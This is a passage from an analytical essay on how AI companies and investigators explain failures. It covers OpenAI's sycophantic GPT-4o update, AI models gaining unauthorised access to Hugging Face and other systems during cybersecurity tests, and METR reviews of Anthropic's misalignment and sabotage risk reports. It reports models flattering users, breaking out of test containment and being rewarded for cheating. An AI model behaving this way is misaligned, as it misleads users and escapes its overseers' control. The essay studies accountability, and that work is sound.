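The testers' doubts are hard to weigh in hindsight. OpenAI writes that, looking back, these doubts "were hinting at something important". Perhaps they were, but testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If testers often thought a model felt slightly off, ignoring them in April was more reasonable than it now appears. OpenAI could have reported how often testers had such doubts.

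The account also contains promises that outsiders can check later. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. Critics can cite this promise if the company again overrules its testers because users like a model. OpenAI also promised to publish the known limitations of smaller updates, after admitting that the notes for this one contained too little information.

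Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the account against OpenAI. It quotes the passage about the thumbs-up signal and concludes that the company was "optimizing for immediate gratification over potentially harmful outcomes". OpenAI had described an effect it failed to notice, but the brief makes it sound more like a deliberate preference. A company that expects its account to be read this way has an incentive to publish less next time.

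### What employees told The New York Times

OpenAI's stated reason is unusual because it can be checked against a second source. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the launch for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

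| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For launching | Automated tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update | Trial users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily |
| Against launching | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter people and keep them talking |
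| What decided the matter | Positive signals from trial users | Performance metrics |
| What replaced the update | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | The version from late March, which had also been too sycophantic |

In both accounts, results from users outweighed the doubts of expert staff. This match is fairly good evidence that OpenAI gave its actual reason, at least in outline, because the anonymous employees had no obvious motive to support the company's version.

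It is less clear which results mattered. OpenAI wrote that users liked the update. Four employees told the reporters that users also returned to it more often, and the article describes how often users returned as an important measure at OpenAI by then. Returning users are valuable to a company under commercial pressure, whether or not the conversations are good for them. A suspicious reader might conclude that OpenAI launched the update to keep people coming back and later gave a more flattering reason.

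The article doesn't establish that the return figures were decisive. It presents them as one of the update's advantages, then reports that "performance metrics won out over vibes" without attributing this to anyone or specifying a metric. OpenAI's own account includes "usage patterns" in a general list of what its trials measure, so the company didn't conceal that it looks at them. To tell whether the figures were decisive, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done if trial users had liked the update but returned no more often than before, and neither account contains enough information to work that out.

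The people involved may not have seen a difference between the two reasons. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the reporters that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who believed this could look at the return figures and honestly report that users liked the update. The article also describes an October 2025 memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The memo shows how much the company cared about such figures six months later, but it is weak evidence about the April launch.

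The accounts differ more seriously over what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the people who approved the launch may have overruled a warning about a specific problem. That would have been harder to justify than overruling a vague feeling, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

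Both versions could be true. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it may not have counted messages in a Slack channel as part of formal testing. The article places the channel before the launch but gives no date. The employees also knew the outcome when they recalled these events, so they may remember any doubts they had as clearer than they were. The Slack messages would be much better evidence, and OpenAI could publish them or a court could order the company to produce them.

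### An unexplained choice in the remedy

OpenAI explained the launch of the April update better than it explained the rollback. In its post-mortem, it told users that they were back on an earlier version with more balanced responses. They were presumably more balanced than the April update's. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the earlier version was one of those updates.

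The reporters also say that OpenAI chose the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company did not want to lose those improvements. This choice is ethically significant because it benefited people who used ChatGPT for technical work but left people who relied on it emotionally at risk. The decision affected hundreds of millions of users a day. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although they don't attribute these to any one version.

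OpenAI may have had good reasons not to go back to an even older version, which could have had faults of its own, and the company needed to act within days. But its post-mortem mentions neither this option nor the improvements it would have lost. The company wrote at length about how it should have weighed users' wellbeing against good test results, but left out this similar choice from the same week.

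This may be a common weakness of post-mortems. Their writers concentrate on the decision that failed. The decisions made in response are just as recent and may be just as important, but nobody has asked the company to justify them because nobody yet knows how they will turn out.

### Tracing faults in code

The blameless format works better when the failure was a technical fault that nobody chose. In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

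One fault sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, but after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic between servers, that rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, caused by an error in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip), could make Claude skip the most probable next word.

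Anthropic names no engineers, and naming them would add little. Where people did make choices, it usually gives short, specific reasons. Engineers removed an old workaround "because we believed we'd solved the root cause", and this exposed the compiler problem. They also replaced an approximate calculation, which they had used because it was much faster, with the exact one. They accepted a small loss of efficiency because "Model quality is non-negotiable". A reader learns the alternative and the drawback of the choice, and for the workaround, that the reason was mistaken.

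Anthropic also describes a trade-off that affects its users more directly. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which made the faults harder to find. The company accepts this difficulty and promises tools for investigating complaints "without sacrificing user privacy".

The post-mortem includes code excerpts and an internal Slack message about the compiler error, so a skilled reader can compare part of the explanation with material from the work. OpenAI published nothing similar about the sycophantic update. Code is easier to publish than an argument between colleagues and less likely to embarrass anyone.

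In the post-mortem, Anthropic also denies ever reducing the quality of its models "due to demand, time of day, or server load", a claim that is much harder to check. A company short of computing power would have an obvious motive to do this. The three faults are a good alternative explanation for the bad answers, but finding them doesn't rule out such a policy, so readers have to trust the company's denial.

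### Staff who advised against stopping a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool had alerted staff to a possible problem, and they traced it to a cybersecurity test. According to the report, "the on-call response staff advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

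OpenAI doesn't give a reason with this statement. Several would fit, and each would call for a different remedy. The staff may have thought that such alerts were normal during a test of hacking skills, in which case they needed better guidance on what was abnormal. They may have doubted that they had the authority to stop the test, and if they lacked it, the company needed to give it to them. Or they may have worried about wasting an expensive run, in which case managers needed to make clear that stopping a test would not count against anyone.

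The word "advised" also leaves it uncertain who made the decision, because people who advise normally advise someone else, and OpenAI doesn't identify that person. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that the test didn't need to stop, which is a natural reading of OpenAI's report but not the only one. OpenAI also doesn't say who approved resuming its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after it had responded to a related security problem, although it lists the protections that staff had added by then. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood how significant some of the events were, which helps to explain their conduct but not the on-call staff's.

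Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI gives clearer reasons for how it designed the tests. It switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It also allowed limited access to websites and software because some of the work needed it, and writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat "at the time". These are reasonable explanations of an ethically significant choice, and the second describes the trade-off. OpenAI explains much less about how staff responded to the warnings.

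Two days after OpenAI's report appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, complained in a newsletter that it contained essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees and concluded, "That's not the full report we need" (*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). Mowshowitz also pointed to late May, when an OpenAI team had noticed early signs of trouble and, in Mowshowitz's account, decided not to halt the work or tell senior staff. OpenAI's timeline for May records that a team noticed something, but includes no decision about what to do.

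OpenAI could reply that the report had a different purpose. According to its introduction, the report "focuses on the technical lessons learned" and is meant to help other AI companies improve their safeguards. The company was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. Covering the two separately is sensible if the review is also published, but OpenAI promised only that it would inform improvements to its procedures. The company also presented the report as an explanation of why its existing safeguards had failed. Those safeguards include the people who can stop a test, so their reasons belong in the explanation.

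OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a fair admission that doesn't overstate how obvious the danger was. But the sentence doesn't mention anyone who saw a signal and chose what to do about it.

The report's plan for the future has more about people. OpenAI intends to define which events staff must report to more senior colleagues, which teams must take part in the response, and who has the right to pause a test or approve its restart. Perhaps those rights were unclear in June, which would explain why the report doesn't identify a decision-maker. The plan doesn't require a record of why staff let a test continue, though one dated sentence in the incident log would often be enough.

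### Explaining the models' behaviour

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a much longer assessment. The assessment mainly covers the models' behaviour, as Anthropic intended, and refers readers to another post for the changes to the company's security.

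The assessment does explain two choices by Anthropic's staff. They relied on AI agents to go through roughly 141,000 records because this was quicker than a fuller search, and so they missed the fourth case at first. They also said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made "such strong claims" about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what the models had written. It says it did so because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

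This is a good rationale because it includes both the benefit the company wanted (early disclosure) and the drawback it accepted (a less reliable analysis), and readers can compare the July account with the correction. Anthropic's new caution about its models would also be useful to readers of company post-mortems, since a company's statement of what its staff believed isn't proof that they believed it.

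The assessment is less informative about how the tests became unsafe. Anthropic attributes all four incidents to a misconfiguration in one outside partner's tests, which left the models connected to the internet. "Misconfiguration" is convenient in a blameless account because it can mean a typing error, a skipped check or a decision to save time. The models also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic describes as standard for this kind of test. That is common practice, but OpenAI gave a better reason, which was that it wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards. More may emerge about the staff, because Anthropic has agreed to let the independent evaluator METR speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

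Meta's account is less detailed. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports an August statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a company it had hired, and said it was investigating. The statement partly departs from the blameless format by naming a contractor, but it doesn't explain any decision by Meta's own staff, such as how they checked Irregular's arrangements before letting the test go ahead.

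In a letter about the incident, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued that the models' repeated access to the internet pointed to serious problems with the industry's testing norms. The office called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. A legal duty to disclose would come closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than a voluntary statement from Meta, though a company could disclose an incident without giving its reasons for any decision.

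### Which failures companies explain

The companies in these cases were all under some pressure to publish. Users complained about the sycophantic update as soon as it appeared, and about Claude's answers for weeks. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were involved. According to Fortune (2026), Meta confirmed its incident after the technology news site The Information reported it. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are a partial exception, because Anthropic found the cases by searching its own records, although it began that review after OpenAI's announcement.

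Many harmful decisions never create this kind of pressure. Google expects a post-mortem after events such as an outage, data loss, an emergency rollback of a release or a monitoring failure, and others in the company can also ask for one. If a lender sets a threshold that leads it to refuse too many people who would have repaid, none of those events occurs, and the refused applicants cannot ask for a post-mortem.

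In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often companies tell investors about known AI failures. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and could link 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that the company filed with the US financial regulator in the following 12 months.

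| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, but no clear description of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general warnings about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

General warnings were therefore very common, but only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm involved in the incident. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two groups and found no disclosures that their searches had missed.

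Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had affected their financial results or led to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its self-driving car business, Cruise. The researchers classed 42 incidents as severe, and in two of those cases companies disclosed either the incident or its legal consequences. There were too few disclosures to establish whether an incident's severity affects disclosure.

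These low figures don't mean that the companies broke the law. US companies have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of these incidents may not have qualified. During the study period, no US rule specifically required listed companies to report AI incidents. The researchers also didn't search company blogs, where AI companies usually publish their post-mortems, so a company could have explained an incident fully and still be listed in the table as disclosing nothing.

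Even so, the study suggests that companies seldom volunteer bad news about AI in the documents investors rely on. A 2012 US law changed the rules so that large private firms can avoid filing such documents at all. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues for reversing those changes.

Chincholikar and Chawla counted disclosures of incidents whether or not they explained a decision, so the share of incidents for which a filing gave such reasons could be lower than 1.3 percent. Their sample also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies. The database depends on media reports, so it systematically misses failures that a company noticed, repaired and never mentioned.

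## Investigations by outsiders

A company that writes its own post-mortem chooses which decisions to explain. An outsider who can question its staff and read its files may learn about the others. After two accidents involving self-driving cars, investigators found reasons that the companies had never published. Since then, outsiders given access by AI companies have mostly studied the models and have learned less about the companies' staff.

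### Why Uber's test car did not brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over if needed. US regulators had invited companies testing such cars to publish a safety assessment, but Uber had not published one. Outsiders therefore knew little about how its cars would react to someone in the road.

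The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. The board can issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. Its investigators examined the car's recorded data and Uber's procedures, and interviewed Uber's staff. Uber's engineers helped interpret the data, because companies involved in an accident normally take part in the board's technical work.

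The investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which made her path hard to predict. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay deliberately, and told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make a car brake or swerve violently because of something harmless. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If not, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking,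 partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

This explanation contains most of a rationale: the choice, the alternative of braking at once, and the problem Uber wanted to avoid. Uber relied on the employee behind the wheel to handle the risk it had accepted. But about five months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each car from two people to one, and on the night of the crash that person was looking at her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes.

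False alarms may not have been the only reason for the delay. The investigators could confirm how the software worked, but they relied on Uber for the reason. In November 2018 Business Insider reported, from internal documents and interviews with employees, that managers had been pressing for smoother rides, partly because Uber's new chief executive was due to try the car. The two reasons could both be true, since false alarms make a ride uncomfortable as well as dangerous. To separate them, we would need to know whether Uber would have programmed the delay even without a planned demonstration. The board also didn't establish why the design didn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks, which may have been a deliberate simplification or an oversight.

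The public learned why the car had waited, and Uber removed the delay after the crash. The board cannot punish anyone, and US law prevents people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The only person convicted was the employee, who had not chosen the delay and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Why Cruise didn't mention the dragging

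On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists about the hit-and-run driver but not about the dragging, and its staff did not mention it in meetings with officials the next day. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars.

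Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its response, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Cruise gave it access to files and staff. The lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

They found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging before the first meeting with officials. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news coverage that blamed their car for the original collision. Staff planned to play the full video at the meetings and let officials see for themselves what had happened. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

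The lawyers had found the reason for an omission, and nobody could have worked out that reason from Cruise's public statement. The messages are particularly good evidence because staff wrote many of them before the permit suspension, when they had less reason to defend themselves. A reader would need such messages to check the hypothetical lender's false statement about protecting borrowers.

The firm's judgement about motives is weaker. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not show employees had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, and the firm could not make officials testify about what they saw on the video. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000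 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion about intent.

### Six days at OpenAI

In late July and August 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The first visit to OpenAI's premises, at the end of July, was to last two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice in August, for a total of six days.

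OpenAI asked them to examine how the models had behaved from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the scope. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the company didn't need to stop the test, but the inquiry was not designed to find out why they gave that advice. The decision in late May not to halt the work, which Mowshowitz had criticised, came before this period.

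According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the researchers' analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37. The analysis can't confirm the reasons OpenAI gave for its choices, because the researchers did not see the company's report before publication and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI had separately engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

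In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI with inviting outsiders at all, but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The outside researchers had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the incident. They also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the incident.

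The researchers' own account is more positive, saying that OpenAI was "very forthcoming in answering our questions" and shared more data when they asked. After they pointed out in their second draft report that the records were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a fuller set on the third visit. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote afterwards that these records had greatly changed their understanding of what happened. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the researchers would probably have published a less accurate account, perhaps without realising it.

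The researchers could have interviewed the on-call staff within the same six days if their remit had included staff decisions. Their remit was therefore the main limit on what they could learn about people's reasons, and more time with the models' records would not have removed that limit.

### Reviewing Anthropic's case that risk was low

Outsiders can also examine a company's reasoning before anything goes wrong. Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that the chance of its models contributing to a catastrophe is low. Such a report is a justification for continuing to use and develop those models. METR has reviewed several of these reports.

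*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one such argument from August 2026, about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

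The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could therefore be right to conclude that the risk is low, but still trust the monitoring too much. If the risk is low mainly because of what the models can't yet do, that conclusion may soon be out of date as models become more capable, even if every safeguard stays in place.

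This review tested whether Anthropic's reasons supported its conclusion. It could not show whether those reasons had persuaded the people in charge to go ahead, since the reviewers used a single document and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had more material a year earlier, when it used internal files and written answers and interviewed key employees for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

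Reviewers can also get a company to improve its reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on a different danger, that AI models might automate AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

A reviewer with more access may also dispute a company's conclusions, not only the quality of its argument. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed one of the early-warning thresholds that Anthropic had set in advance to signal growing danger.

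### What investigators need to trace a cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that investigators of AI failures need three kinds of records. Activity logs contain all of a system's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model wrote. System documentation covers how developers built the system and what they changed in each version. The third kind covers the tools the system used, such as a web browser, and what it did with them.

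Ezell and colleagues borrowed their approach from safety-critical fields. Aviation investigators, for example, use a scheme that sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision, and organisational influences. The AI version has levels for errors by the AI system, the circumstances in which it was working, and its design and training, but no separate level for supervision or the organisation.

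This affects which causes an investigator is likely to find. Ezell and colleagues attribute OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, one of their examples, to changes in how the company trained the model. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because OpenAI also released the update after some of its own testers had expressed doubts. An investigator who used this scheme might never ask about that.

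Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, include more about the organisation. They want companies to preserve changes to design decisions, the assumptions staff made about risk, and the route by which someone could approve a step or refer it to a more senior person. Investigators could then check whether a management choice or a gap in procedure had contributed to the failure. Applied to the April update, the two lists would produce records like these:

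| Record | Recommended by | What it could show about the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Ezell and colleagues | The flattering answers that the model gave |
| Change log | Ezell and colleagues | That OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' ratings |
| Risk assumptions | Sidhu and colleagues | Whether staff had assumed that users would rate flattery poorly |
| Approval route | Sidhu and colleagues | Who approved the launch, and who could have stopped it |

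An investigator with all four records would know whom to question, which she could not learn from OpenAI's post-mortem. She might still need those people's messages from the time, or their testimony, to learn why they gave more weight to trial users than to testers.

Sidhu and colleagues compared three forms for companies to report incidents, which differ in how much they cover causes. On the European Commission's form, companies describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave a definite answer to a later report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes more detailed questions, including whether human error, misuse or overreliance on the system contributed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, would also request technical documents such as model cards and datasheets.

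A company could complete any of these and reveal little about its reasons. For example, "human error" covers both an engineer who typed the wrong setting and a manager who skipped a test to save two weeks. The model cards and datasheets would help only if their writers had explained their choices, and most did not. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

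### What public databases contain

Public databases of AI incidents contain much less. Ezell and colleagues found that the main ones rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, and lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that investigators need. The databases are better for spotting broad trends, such as which industries have the most incidents.

For example, the AI Incident Database lists a chatbot called Luda that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Someone used public information to classify the technical cause as "distributional bias", which roughly means that the training data did not represent people fairly. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records might reveal a more precise cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. An investigator could then ask whoever wrote the instructions to explain them.

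In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure accountability from such records. They took 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the same database and searched the reports for signs of the safeguards that three sets of rules call for. They looked for accountability structures by searching for words related to responsibility or investigation, and found no sign of one in 91.5 percent of cases.

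They describe these structures as "absent", but their method can't show that they were. A newspaper might not mention a company's internal review, or even know about it. One of the three sets of rules is the EU's AI Act, which did not exist when some of the incidents happened, and another is voluntary guidance from a US agency. The 91.5 percent figure is better evidence of how little the public can see than of whether the structures existed. Even a story that mentions an investigation may not explain why anyone made a decision.

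The database relies on media reports, so it favours failures that outsiders noticed. Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The invented lender's threshold would probably not appear, because each refused applicant would know only about her own application and journalists would have no obvious event to report.

### Proposals for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, the day before its researchers first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. Under the proposal, AI companies would keep a systematic log of cases in which their models acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 such cases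 across the industry.

Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active. They would then look for the root causes, for example by checking whether a stage of training had rewarded the bad behaviour. They would also assess whether the company's planned remedy would address those causes. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, search the training data and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

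The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this. Even the full proposal, as The Decoder describes it, mainly concerns the causes of the models' behaviour. An investigator might find that a training run had rewarded cheating, and recommend a change, without asking why the company had chosen that training method or who had seen warning signs. Investigators could ask about this when they interview staff. The proposal would be more useful for accountability if it explicitly included questions about the decisions people made.

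Insurers could also demand explanations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving AI. This would give a company a strong financial reason to cooperate. Many of the contributors work in insurance and have a commercial interest in the market they describe, but the case for the idea doesn't depend on that interest. Its main weakness is that an insurer and its client may both prefer to keep the report private. The reports would also cover only losses that lead to a claim, and most people who are refused a loan never make one.

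Legislators have more power than either. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about incidents involving AI agents. In the written version, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". They do need this information, but congressional committees can also subpoena witnesses and documents, so they could also ask a company's managers for the reasons for their decisions.

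### Confidentiality, candour and cost

Companies have legitimate secrets, and some of what investigators want to publish could help competitors or attackers. OpenAI allowed the METR and Redwood researchers to quote no more than 30 passages of its models' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. Activity logs may also contain users' personal information, which is partly why companies often delete them quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an investigator who arrived two months after an incident might have found them already deleted.

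METR's partial solution was to negotiate the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from its November review, and whether any of the findings depended significantly on the removed material. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know that it exists. The objection also applies more to technical details than to people's reasons. A manager's decision not to delay a launch may be embarrassing, but it is rarely a trade secret.

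The objection about candour is harder to answer. A company that expects investigators to read its files may write less down, and one that expects bad publicity may not invite them. METR, which depends on good relationships with AI companies, admits to feeling this pressure at OpenAI. Its researchers knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. They are unusually frank that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing, though they stand by their main conclusions.

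A legal right of access would remove part of the problem, because investigators would no longer need an invitation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, argued after the inquiry that society should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access. The NTSB has such a right, and the ban on using its reports in damages lawsuits makes it less risky for companies to be open with the board, but also makes it harder for victims to use what the board learns. The anonymous reporting system that Trout and colleagues recommend, modelled on one for aviation, would involve a similar trade-off. People might report mistakes more honestly, and engineers could learn from them, but nobody could hold a particular company to account.

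Even with a legal right, investigators would need money and expertise. The METR and Redwood researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in their short investigation. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical knowledge to analyse AI incidents in depth. If the law required companies to report every minor incident, as some researchers recommend, officials would have many more reports to read.

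However, most of the work at OpenAI was analysing more than a thousand very long records of what the models had done. Finding out why people made a decision can take much less. An investigator at the invented lender would need the minutes of one meeting and an hour with the finance director, if someone had kept the minutes and the investigator had the right to ask for them.
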